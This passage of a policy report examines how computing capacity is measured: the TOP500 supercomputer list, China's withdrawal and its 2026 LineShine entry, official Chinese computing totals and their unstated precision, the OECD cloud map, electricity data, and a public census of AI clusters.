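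The participants recommended about ten years of sharply higher public investment, especially in new kinds of processor. They also wanted to modernise export controls, which they believed hurt American companies and did little to slow foreign ones. It is hard to say how much the meeting changed, because the Energy Department had already begun its programme to build an exascale computer, one that reaches an exaFLOP/s. Michael Feldman, writing on the TOP500's own website, was wary of the tone and called his article *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC* (2017).

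The list gave officials a simple way to present the competition. Slides for the Energy Department's scientific advisers (DOE Office of Science, 2017) put the Chinese and American shares of the list at 34 per cent each.

Britain used the list in much the same way. A UK government (2021) review counted 12 British systems, with 1.4 per cent of the list's total performance. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google executive, put Britain's share of "global compute capacity" at 1.3 per cent and ranked the country tenth in the world by Rmax. It noted that Britain had no system in the top 25 and that its best public system, ARCHER2, was 56 times less powerful than America's Frontier. Partly on that basis, the panel recommended building an exascale machine and a separate national resource for AI research.

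The 1.3 per cent appears to be a share of the list, like the 2021 figure, and the list covers much less than the world's capacity. The review's evidence shows two of the problems with using the list to measure capacity. The review stated that China had already deployed exascale machines, but its table of the most powerful systems contained no Chinese machine. It also listed Leonardo, an Italian system, at 175 petaFLOP/s in that table but at "10 exaflops of AI performance" in the text, which is 57 times as much. The case for more British computing did not depend on the exact percentage, and the panel had also consulted users. But the panel had no comparable ranking for AI machines, which it considered the more urgent need.

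Britain's position has since improved. According to ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?*, Isambard-AI in Bristol entered the list in 11th place, with 216.5 petaFLOP/s. The Tony Blair Institute notes that Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights used TOP500 data in their national AI indexes, so a machine missing from the list can also lower a country's apparent standing in AI.

### China's rise and withdrawal

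China first topped the TOP500 list in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, built by the National University of Defense Technology, and lost first place to Japan the following June. The university's Tianhe-2 led from June 2013, as Lobner (2016) records, and TaihuLight replaced it three years later. TaihuLight kept first place through the November 2017 list.

American restrictions followed these successes. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. It said they had used American parts in the Tianhe machines, which it believed were supporting work on nuclear explosives. The listing stopped Intel from supplying the processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, and the university designed its own. In June 2019 the department added the computer maker Sugon and the institute behind the Sunway machines,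 along with several affiliated chip companies. In April 2021 it added seven more organisations, including the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

The listings did not end Chinese participation at once. In June 2020 China had 226 systems on the list and the United States 114, according to ITPro's *ARM-fitted supercomputer now the most powerful in the world*. Lenovo had built most of the Chinese systems. The count is a poor guide to the largest machines, since a country can fill the lower half of the list with fairly ordinary clusters.

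Accounts of when China withdrew differ by several years, mainly because they date different things:

- **2017.** In *TOP500 at ISC’26* (2026), George Cozma calls LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years. That is true of first place but cannot be true of submissions. The speed needed to get onto the list rises every six months, so many of the 226 systems of 2020 must have entered after 2017.
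- **2021.** China's first exascale machines were reportedly running by then, and their owners did not enter them.
- **2022.** Chinese owners stopped reporting any systems at all, according to Pilz and colleagues.
- **2023.** TechSpot (2026) dates the absence from this year. ITPro notes that China had no machine in the top ten after June 2023. This was the delayed effect of the earlier decisions: TaihuLight, by then seven years old, fell to 11th place that November as newer foreign systems entered.

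China probably withheld its most powerful new machines from the list starting in 2021, and nearly all its other new machines starting in 2022. Older entries stayed until faster machines displaced them, so the Chinese total fell gradually, reaching 30 by June 2026 according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

Pilz and colleagues suppose that the owners wanted to reduce scrutiny and avoid American sanctions. That fits the timing, since the United States had put the builders of machines disclosed up to 2017 on the Entity List because of those machines. But no Chinese authority has explained the decision, and some owners may just have followed instructions.

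### The machines China did not enter

Outsiders learned about the missing machines mainly from Chinese scientists, who still wanted to publish. Two names that recur are OceanLight, a successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3. The team that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize simulated a quantum computer on "a new Sunway supercomputer". Its paper described a run on about 42 million processor cores, at 1.2 exaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 4.4 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. At 390 cores per chip, the run used about 107,500 chips. Multiplying that number by an estimate of each chip's speed gives an estimate of the machine's peak performance.

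This method works fairly well for peak speed. It gives a minimum size for the machine, because a team may have used only part of it. It does not give a LINPACK score, and a result at 32-bit precision or lower cannot replace one.

Jack Dongarra, one of the founders of the list and a developer of LINPACK, became the most widely quoted authority on these systems. Soon after Fugaku took first place in 2020, he said in Communications of the ACM that he expected three American exascale machines, and possibly some in China, within about a year. He later said that specialists knew the general design and capability of the Chinese machines from published research, and that they had been running for some time. Trade publications credited OceanLight and Tianhe-3 with unofficial LINPACK scores of roughly one exaFLOP/s each. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to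 have several exascale-class systems.

If so, China had an exascale machine about a year before 2022, when the list recorded Frontier as the first. The forecast from the 2016 meeting looks more accurate if OceanLight is counted. On the list, Japan took the lead in 2020 and the United States in 2022. With OceanLight included, China was probably ahead in 2021, close to the date the participants had suggested. The evidence for OceanLight's existence and approximate size is strong, but its LINPACK score is much less certain.

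### LineShine

On 23 June 2026 LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place. It scored 2.198 exaFLOP/s on LINPACK, which was 80 per cent of its peak of 2.736 and more than a fifth higher than El Capitan's score. It drew 42.2 megawatts to El Capitan's 29.7 and was somewhat less efficient, at 52 billion operations per second per watt against 61.

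Unlike the other four exascale machines on the list, it has no GPUs or other accelerators. It uses only LX2s, general-purpose processors of Chinese design with 304 cores each. The published details are consistent with one another. The list gives 13,789,440 cores, or 45,360 processors, and Cozma reports a quoted 64-bit speed of 60.3 teraFLOP/s per processor. Multiplying the number of processors by that speed gives 2.735 exaFLOP/s, almost exactly the listed peak.

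LineShine also took first place on HPCG, with 22.0 petaFLOP/s. That is only 0.8 per cent of its peak, but El Capitan reaches 0.6 per cent and TaihuLight 0.3, so LineShine's designers seem to have dealt with part of the memory problem that the Americans noticed in 2016. On HPL-MxP, which allows low-precision arithmetic, LineShine came fourth, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s against El Capitan's 16.7. El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast on this benchmark as on LINPACK, compared with 3.6 times for LineShine, because El Capitan's accelerators have circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

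Observers disagreed about why China had disclosed it. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. Chinese coverage supports the idea that Beijing wanted to show self-sufficiency. In *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026), 翁 stresses that the Shenzhen centre built the machine without access to American GPUs and controls the whole system, from chips to software. Tech Edition's *China regains top position in global supercomputer rankings* quotes Dongarra telling The New York Times that the Chinese had "upped us" with a system that did not rely on GPUs.

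Another possible reason is that disclosure had become less risky. The Shenzhen centre had already been on the Entity List for five years, and a machine with Chinese processors has fewer foreign suppliers for Washington to cut off. The scientists also stood to gain recognition. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) celebrates the team's leader, Lu Yutong, who collected the award in Hamburg. Work done on the machine became a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, according to 翁. A team that publishes its results also cannot easily keep the computer secret.

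These explanations are compatible, and none implies that China has resumed general disclosure. Its return to the list looks more like a decision about one machine that showed Chinese engineering at its best. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remained off the list, and TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

The result is weak evidence about China's AI computing capacity. Tom's Hardware argued that LineShine and GPU-based machines were not competing for the same work. LineShine's measured HPL-MxP speed is below the theoretical 16-bit peak of 10,000 H100s, 9.9 exaFLOP/s, and companies have built far larger clusters. A foreign government could reasonably conclude from LineShine that China can make tens of thousands of fast processors for science, but could not work out how many AI chips China has.

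### Eagle, Fugaku and Colossus

Machines ranked close together on the TOP500 can differ widely in their capacity for AI. In June 2026 Eagle ranked seventh, with 561 petaFLOP/s, and Fugaku ninth, with 442, so Eagle was 1.3 times as fast. Pilz and colleagues compare their peak speeds at 8-bit precision, where Eagle's 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is 6.7 times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10¹⁸.

The gap comes from the processors. AnandTech's *New #1 Supercomputer* gives Fugaku's peak as 0.54 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits, 1.07 at 32, 2.15 at 16 and 4.30 at 8, so its speed doubles each time the precision halves. Eagle's H100s gain almost thirtyfold over the same range. The 8-bit comparison is slightly uneven because Fugaku's figure is for integer arithmetic and Eagle's is for floating-point. This hardly affects the result, since Eagle also leads by about 6.6 times at 16 bits.

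Whether Fugaku is better or worse than Eagle depends on the workload. Fugaku ranks third on HPCG, which shows that it handles simulations with heavy memory traffic very well. A health or climate ministry might therefore prefer it to Eagle, though an AI company would not.

Eagle also shows that a company may choose to reveal only a small part of its computing capacity. When Eagle entered the list in third place in November 2023, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich called it a "tiny fraction" of a much larger supercomputer. The list recorded only the part on which Microsoft had run the test.

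Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that had 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, is not on the list. Eagle achieved about 39 teraFLOP/s per chip on LINPACK. At that rate, 200,000 similar chips would score roughly 7.8 exaFLOP/s, about three and a half times LineShine's score. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, and xAI may not have linked all its chips in a way that suits LINPACK. But even at half Eagle's rate per chip, Colossus would be well ahead of everything on the list. An AI company may therefore own the world's fastest machine by the 64-bit standard, even though that standard matters little to its business.

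AI companies have little reason to enter their clusters in the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues point out that a LINPACK run takes a cluster and its engineers away from profitable work. Companies can get publicity from their own announcements while staying vague about details that competitors would like to know. In *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (2026), Stokel-Walker likewise describes the benchmark as a distraction for owners of private clusters.

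The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). It is a public research centre, so secrecy and commerce do not explain every gap. The same article notes that centres that stay out may still run LINPACK as a routine check on a new machine, in which case a score exists but outsiders never see it.

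### The list of November 2026

The next edition, published on 16 November 2026, had 27 new systems, or 5.4 per cent of the list, down from 45 a year earlier. Shilov reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) that 27 was the lowest number in the list's 33 years. The top ten did not change. The fastest new system, a South Korean machine built with Nvidia chips, came 12th with 342.6 petaFLOP/s.

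The total still grew by 4.4 per cent in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, and the slowest machine on the list needed 2.857 petaFLOP/s, up from 2.662 in June. 翁 quotes the organisers as concluding that growth had shifted to "AI factories", meaning large commercial data centres for AI. That shift is probably the main reason for the fall in new entries, but the list cannot show how much of the fall comes from public centres buying fewer machines and how much from owners not entering machines they bought.

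The country totals also need careful reading. 新华网's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, put the United States first with 163 systems and China seventh with 18. China had 12 fewer systems on the list than in June, most likely because old machines no longer met the rising minimum speed. Its position is much stronger by speed, since LineShine alone accounts for 11 per cent of the list's total performance. Both rankings leave out China's other exascale machines.

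### The case for keeping the list

The list's main advantage is that it has used the same kind of measurement for 33 years. The CTP metric lasted about 15 years, and the H100-equivalent is a few years old. A LINPACK score also comes from a completed run whose answer the program checks, whereas analysts who estimate a country's stock of AI chips have to guess at prices, shipments and smuggling.

The list's total performance has grown more slowly since 2016. Dongarra's 2016 slides for the DOE Office of Science give the total as 1.17 teraFLOP/s in June 1993 and 567 petaFLOP/s in June 2016, which is growth of about 77 per cent a year. From then until November 2026, growth averaged about 40 per cent a year. Some of the slowdown reflects machines missing from the list, particularly Chinese and commercial ones, but much of it is probably real, because the total covers hundreds of public centres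 that have continued to take part. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing was more than tripling each year over part of the same period.

Researchers can also use the series to study what computing contributes to science. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) compared each country's total listed performance from 1995 to 2024 with its number of breakthrough papers. These were highly cited papers that introduced a new term and combined AI with high-performance computing. Countries with more computing had more such papers. The team acknowledges that this is a correlation, and large countries tend to have more of both. The list also understates China's performance in the last few years of the period. Still, no other public source would have allowed a comparison over three decades.

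The list is most informative about the machines it was designed for. The largest are national facilities, which *Communications of the ACM* compares to the Hubble Space Telescope. Their work on climate, materials and nuclear physics still mostly needs 64-bit arithmetic, as do the simulations used to maintain nuclear weapons. El Capitan's score directly measures the machine the United States uses for those simulations, although it does not show how much of the machine's time goes to weapons. American, European and Japanese laboratories still enter their leading systems, so an analyst can compare their capacity for scientific work with some confidence, preferably using HPCG as well as LINPACK. For China, the analyst has one recent score at the top of the list and has to estimate the performance of its other large machines from what their users publish.

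## Official counts: the OECD's cloud map and China's exaflop totals

Governments are better placed than the TOP500's compilers to find out what AI clusters companies own, because they can require companies to report them. Until recently, few governments had tried. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, found that governments lacked both data on AI computing and a targeted plan for it.

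The OECD has since mapped where cloud companies rent out AI chips, and China now announces a national total several times a year. Anyone can check the OECD's map against the companies' websites, but it contains no quantities. Outsiders cannot check China's total, and officials often leave out the numerical precision it is based on.

### The OECD's map of cloud regions

The OECD's 2023 blueprint advised governments to look at how much computing they had, how effectively people could use it and how secure the supply was. To measure the first of these, the OECD and researchers from Oxford University Innovation chose a narrow question: in which countries does a public cloud rent out AI chips? Small companies, universities and public agencies can all use a public cloud, and the providers publish what they offer. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the method, which has four steps:

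1. Choose the largest cloud providers. The method covers nine, which together receive more than 70 per cent of the world's spending on public cloud services.
2. List each provider's cloud regions. A region is a physical hub from which customers rent machines.
3. Record the types of AI chip on offer in each region, using the providers' websites and the menus that customers see.
4. Group the regions by country, then sort the countries by whether they have chips suited to training large models, chips suited only to running them, or neither.

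A 2023 pilot covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of those regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had chips suited to training AI models, four had chips suited only to running them, and the other 21 had no AI chips in a public cloud. A university in one of those 21 countries had to rent chips abroad or find a machine outside the public cloud.

The OECD itself states the method's main limit, which is that it records whether a type of chip is present in a region but not how many there are. A region with 50 H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. A country moves up a category when its first suitable chip arrives, and adding more does not change its position. The map would therefore have missed most of the growth in AI computing since 2023.

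The OECD's cloud map also leaves out government machines and private clusters, so neither Britain's Isambard-AI nor xAI's Colossus would appear. The OECD warns against reading the results as a score, because a country may sensibly choose to rent computing abroad. The method is cheap and repeatable, and the OECD now uses its results in the data pages of *AI Compute*. The OECD plans to automate data collection and add more providers and chip types, which would widen the map's coverage but still not show how much computing capacity there is.

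### How China arrives at a total

Chinese officials publish figures for "computing power", which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology defines as the sum of general computing power from ordinary servers, "intelligent computing power" from AI chips, and the computing power of supercomputers. The intelligent part comes closest to measuring the country's stock of AI computing.

The fullest public account of the method comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) estimated the stock of AI chips with a simple formula:

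intelligent computing power = sum over the last six years of (chips shipped in the year × average speed of a chip that year)

CAICT treated servers the same way, assuming that equipment lasts six years, and left out personal computers and phones. The shipment figures came from the market research companies IDC and Gartner, and the supercomputer figures mainly from the TOP500 and a similar Chinese list. CAICT converted everything to 32-bit precision. The total for 2020 was 135 exaFLOP/s, or 31 per cent of the world's capacity. AI chips supplied 56 exaFLOP/s of that total. This government estimate therefore relied on market data rather than a count of equipment in data centres.

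The ministry may since have moved to a more direct method. In September 2026 it announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). But officials did not explain in the recent announcements how they reach the total. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that by the end of March a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaFLOP/s. If so, at least a quarter of the total must have come from another source.

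| Date | Intelligent computing power (exaFLOP/s) | Precision stated |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 56 | 32 bits |
| End of 2024 | 90 | No |
| June 2025 | 788 | 16 bits |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | No |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 16 bits |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | No |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | No |

### What precision does to the total

In the table, the ministry's figure for China jumps from 90 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) to 748 at the end of March 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). Chip purchases cannot explain this jump, because if both figures were in the same unit, China would have had to install seven times its existing stock in three months.

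The most likely explanation is that the ministry switched from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. An H100 is nearly 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and an H20 is about 3.4 times as fast. A mixture of such chips could easily produce an eightfold rise in the reported total without any new chips.

A third figure from the same months is inconsistent with the other two. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centres, puts the total for the country's eight main computing hubs at 215.5 exaFLOP/s in March 2025, of which 80.8 per cent, or 174 exaFLOP/s, was intelligent computing power. That is about twice the national figure of three months earlier but less than a quarter of the national figure for the same month. A year later, CGTN reported that the hubs held more than 80 per cent of the country's intelligent computing power. New construction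 favoured the hubs, but hardly enough to explain the difference between those shares, so the hub figure was probably calculated at another precision or covered fewer machines.

The latest total has the same omission. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report the announcement by Xie Cun, a bureau chief at the ministry, that intelligent computing power had reached 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September, up 146 per cent in a year. The ministry repeated the figure on 24 November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026), again with no precision. The possible readings differ enormously when converted into H100s:

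| If officials counted 2,592 exaFLOP/s at | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| 64 bits, or ordinary 32 bits | 38.7 million |
| 16 bits | 2.6 million |
| 16 bits with sparsity, or 8 bits | 1.3 million |
| 8 bits with sparsity | 0.65 million |

The first row can't be right, because it is nearly double the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole world. The reported growth supports the second row. China Daily reported that the June 2026 total was up 177 per cent on the year before, which implies a June 2025 total of about 788 exaFLOP/s, and CAICT labels that figure as 16-bit. The current series is therefore almost certainly 16-bit too. It is unknown whether the series includes the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse calculations, so even this reading could be wrong by a factor of two.

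The unit has confused careful analysts. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared China's 2025 target of 300 exaFLOP/s with the 2.21 million H100s it expected leading American AI companies to hold by the end of 2024. It counted each chip at 4 petaFLOP/s, for a total of 8,840 exaFLOP/s, about 30 times the target. But 4 petaFLOP/s is the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. At 16 bits without sparsity, the same chips total about 2,190 exaFLOP/s, seven times the target, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic they total 148, half the target. The Chinese target also included ordinary servers. The CSIS essay suggests that the target may have been a "calculated feint" to avoid alarming Washington, but a simpler explanation for why it looked so small seems to be that it was stated in an old-fashioned unit.

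The opposite mistake makes China's capacity look larger. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compared China's March 2026 total of 1,882 exaFLOP/s with the Chinese machines then on the TOP500. Most of the gap comes from comparing the 16-bit peaks of AI chips across the country with measured 64-bit speeds on a voluntary list. The article acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable and estimates that the Chinese total would be 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s by the TOP500's standard.

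Even that is probably too high. Dividing by the H100's ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed, about 15, gives 127 exaFLOP/s. But the H20's ratio is roughly 150, so a stock made up entirely of H20s would come to about 13 exaFLOP/s. For the LX2 processors in LineShine, the ratio is only four, according to the speeds listed by Dongarra (2026). Because the ratio varies so much by chip, nobody can convert a national total from one precision to another without knowing which chips it includes.

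### Comparison with IDC

IDC's forecasts offer a partial check on the official series. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, quotes IDC as expecting 1,037 exaFLOP/s by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The 2025 forecast looked reasonable against the official figure of 788 for June of that year. But Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports a National Data Administration total of 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1,590 exaFLOP/s) for the end of 2025, 53 per cent above the forecast. By September 2026 the ministry's total was within 7 per cent of IDC's forecast for 2028.

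China may have built faster than IDC expected, or the official count may have become broader, for instance by including centres newly connected to the monitoring platform. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations, though estimates based on chip sales can help. The earlier agreement between the two series is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears, because CAICT's method started from IDC's shipment data. IDC prepared its forecast with Inspur, which sells servers and has no obvious reason to favour a low number.

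### Targets and the national network

Officials also use the totals as targets. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other bodies, called for 300 exaFLOP/s of total computing capacity by 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent. That comes to 105 exaFLOP/s of intelligent capacity, and the official figure for June 2025 was more than seven times as high. Because the two figures use different precisions, they can't be compared to work out by how much China beat the target.

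China's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power. In People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026), Guo Liang of CAICT says that planners set it to meet the needs of AI developers and digital industries, and also considered technological competition and security. The target looks undemanding, since reaching it from the September 2026 total would require growth of about 37 per cent a year, a quarter of the recent rate, although a shortage of advanced chips could slow growth.

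Planners want to join this capacity into a national computing network. Under the "East Data, West Computing" programme, China builds data centres in its western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap, and sends them work from the crowded east. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes eight hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. More than 70 fast data links connect the hubs with major regions, and a national platform is gradually linking the systems of 31 provincial-level regions so that customers can find and rent spare capacity.

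Chips are not interchangeable the way electricity from different power stations is, which limits CSIS's comparison of the scheme to an electricity grid. According to CAICT's 2025 report, training a model of more than 100 billion parameters requires a cluster of some 10,000 high-end chips. Many local governments have built smaller centres of around 100 petaFLOP/s, equivalent to about a hundred H100s at 16 bits, which CAICT considers suitable for adapting smaller models or running finished ones. CAICT also reports that China Unicom has trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at 95 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster, but this was a technical trial and does not show that thousands of scattered centres could work as one.

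### Idle capacity and local incentives

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that officials put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 per cent in June 2026. The announcement does not define utilisation. It probably means the share of capacity that customers have rented or that operators have switched on. It can hardly mean the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, since CAICT considers 40 to 50 per cent good for a training cluster and most do worse. If 71.4 per cent of the chips were working, each at 40 per cent of its peak, June's 2,185 exaFLOP/s would yield about 620 exaFLOP/s of useful arithmetic.

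An average also hides empty centres. The 2023 plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects wherever less than half of the existing rack space was in use, so the ministry evidently expected to find some. CAICT reported in 2025 that use varied widely and that centres led by local governments or state-owned investors were a particular concern. It criticised the habit of focusing on construction and neglecting operation, and warned local governments against all rushing to build the same thing. The city of Wuxi, for example, had pooled 3,555 petaFLOP/s from 20 centres on a shared platform. CAICT presents this as a success, but the platform had served only 17 companies, with sales of 24 million yuan (about $3.3 million). The centres may also have had customers outside the platform.

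Local governments have reasons to build, and to report large numbers, even when customers are scarce. CAICT's 2021 white paper ranked provinces on an index that directly included the scale of their computing, and provinces now advertise their places in such rankings. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 88.29 exaFLOP/s and second place in the country. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, reports more than 125 exaFLOP/s and wants to become a "world computing valley". The city has a special fund of 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million in computing vouchers (廉, 2026). Shenzhen's published figure of 62 exaFLOP/s includes centres that were still under construction.

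This is good evidence of a motive but weak evidence that the national total is too high. Local claims could not have inflated the total under the 2021 method, because the shipment data came from market researchers. They could inflate it if the ministry now adds up reports from operators and provinces. The total may also be too low. CSIS argues that Beijing has strategic reasons to conceal its largest clusters, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the official total includes them.

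Policy has begun to shift from building computing capacity to using it. Huanqiu quotes Cao Zhennan, an official at a national supercomputing research centre, on a network through which computing centres share spare capacity. The centres that joined reportedly raised their utilisation by an average of 40 per cent in 2024, which suggests they had considerable unused capacity. In Shanghai, CAICT and the main telecoms companies are promoting the token as a measure of computing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) links this change to how AI companies charge for their models. A count of tokens would exclude idle chips, but the computing needed per token varies between models. A token from a model with 70 billion active parameters takes about ten times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 7 billion.

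### Electricity as an indirect measure

Governments can measure electricity use without choosing a numerical precision, and they already have agencies that collect energy statistics. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires annual reports from data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, with exceptions for defence and civil protection. Operators report their energy and water use, the installed power of their equipment, the heat they reuse and the renewable energy they buy. They also report a measure of server capacity, which is not a count of AI chips. The European Commission publishes the results in aggregate, so outsiders can see national totals but not figures for individual sites.

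The United States started later, in 2026, when the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. The questions cover electricity use, cooling and equipment. The American and European exercises are both meant to help governments plan for energy demand, and neither produces a figure in FLOP/s.

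Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its megawatts takes several uncertain steps. Part of a site's electricity goes to cooling and losses. Operators measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by what the computing equipment uses. China's largest data centres averaged a PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to Global Times, so a site drawing 134 megawatts would have 100 megawatts for its computing equipment. Some of that equipment stores data or serves web pages. A site's rated power may also be far above what it draws. For example, China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, but that figure is not a measure of how many chips are running.

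The choice of chip matters most. LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during its LINPACK run, and its processors have a combined 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaFLOP/s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has nearly the same peak, 9.9 exaFLOP/s, but needs about 14 megawatts. An analyst who applied the H100's efficiency to LineShine's electricity use would estimate its 16-bit peak at almost three times the true figure.

China's figures show that a national electricity total would reveal little about AI. Global Times reports that the country had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the racks had room for about 34 gigawatts of equipment. The 1,590 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing power reported for the same date would need around 2 gigawatts if it all came from H100s, and perhaps 7 or 8 if it all came from H20s. On either assumption, most of the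 rack capacity held ordinary servers or was empty.

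## A census of AI supercomputers built from public sources

Researchers outside government have tried to count AI clusters one by one, using company announcements, news reports and public records. Pilz and colleagues, from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, released the best-documented count in April 2025, covering systems operating by the start of March that year. They built it because company clusters rarely appear on the TOP500 list, and commercial trackers of AI data centres sell their databases without publishing their methods. Epoch AI has since added a count based on satellite images and building permits, and another based on chip sales.

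### What qualifies as an AI supercomputer

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus that could train a large model. To count, a system must have had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer when it started operating. This threshold was less than 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had risen to 2,000 by March 2025. A cluster of 1,500 H100s therefore qualified if it opened in early 2024, but not if it opened in March 2025.

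The team considered other boundaries. Limiting a cluster to one building would have split clusters that span several. Setting a fixed distance between buildings would have required exact locations, which were mostly unknown, and testing whether the chips worked together would have required network details that owners almost never publish. One weakness of the campus rule is that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses at once. The rule also includes clusters whose networks are too slow for large training runs, which the team accepted because an owner can replace the network for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the cluster's cost.

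### From web searches to 470 systems

The team divided the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran nine searches in each, for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster". The searches returned 160 results per window, or about 30,000 in total, which led to more than 20,000 websites. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters the websites mentioned. After removing repeats, the team had about 2,500 possible systems to check by hand.

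Other entries came from existing lists, including the TOP500. That list often gives a machine's accelerator core count, so the team divided that figure by the cores per chip to get a chip count. The team tested this method on machines whose chip counts it already knew.

Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper does not describe their search method, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later been censored or replaced with malware. Researchers can ask for the method, but readers can't check the Chinese entries as easily as the American ones.

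The full dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 355 of them before the analysis:

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single site | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned but not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

These rules probably removed some real systems. The team tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if the chance of duplication was above 25 per cent, so some of the 92 may well have been separate clusters. The country and ownership shares use all 470 systems. The growth trends use only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they started operating in 2019 or later.

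### The power and cost of Colossus

Owners had published power figures for only 15 per cent of the systems. For the rest, the team estimated peak demand from the chips:

power = maximum power of one chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers processors, network switches and storage, and comes from the specifications of an Nvidia server with eight H100s. PUE, the allowance for cooling and electrical losses, was 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the calculation for xAI's Colossus is:

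700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts

The paper rounds this to 300 megawatts. A document from the Memphis utility supports the figure. According to Cleanview, which tracks data centres and their power supplies, xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for another 150. Published and estimated figures had a correlation of 0.97 across the systems that had both.

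The cost formula has a similar form:

hardware cost = price of one chip × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The paper's cost estimates multiply the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for the network between servers, and 0.85 for an assumed large-buyer discount, or about 1.71 overall. The estimate for Colossus is $7 billion, or $35,000 per installed chip, which implies a chip price of about $20,400.

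That is on the low side. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, which would raise the estimated cost of Colossus to between $8.6 billion and $11 billion. But that range allows for some server equipment, so the formula would count part of that equipment twice. Pilz and colleagues say that a system's true cost could differ from their estimate by a factor of about three in either direction. The estimate excludes the building, land and electricity.

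### Growth and ownership

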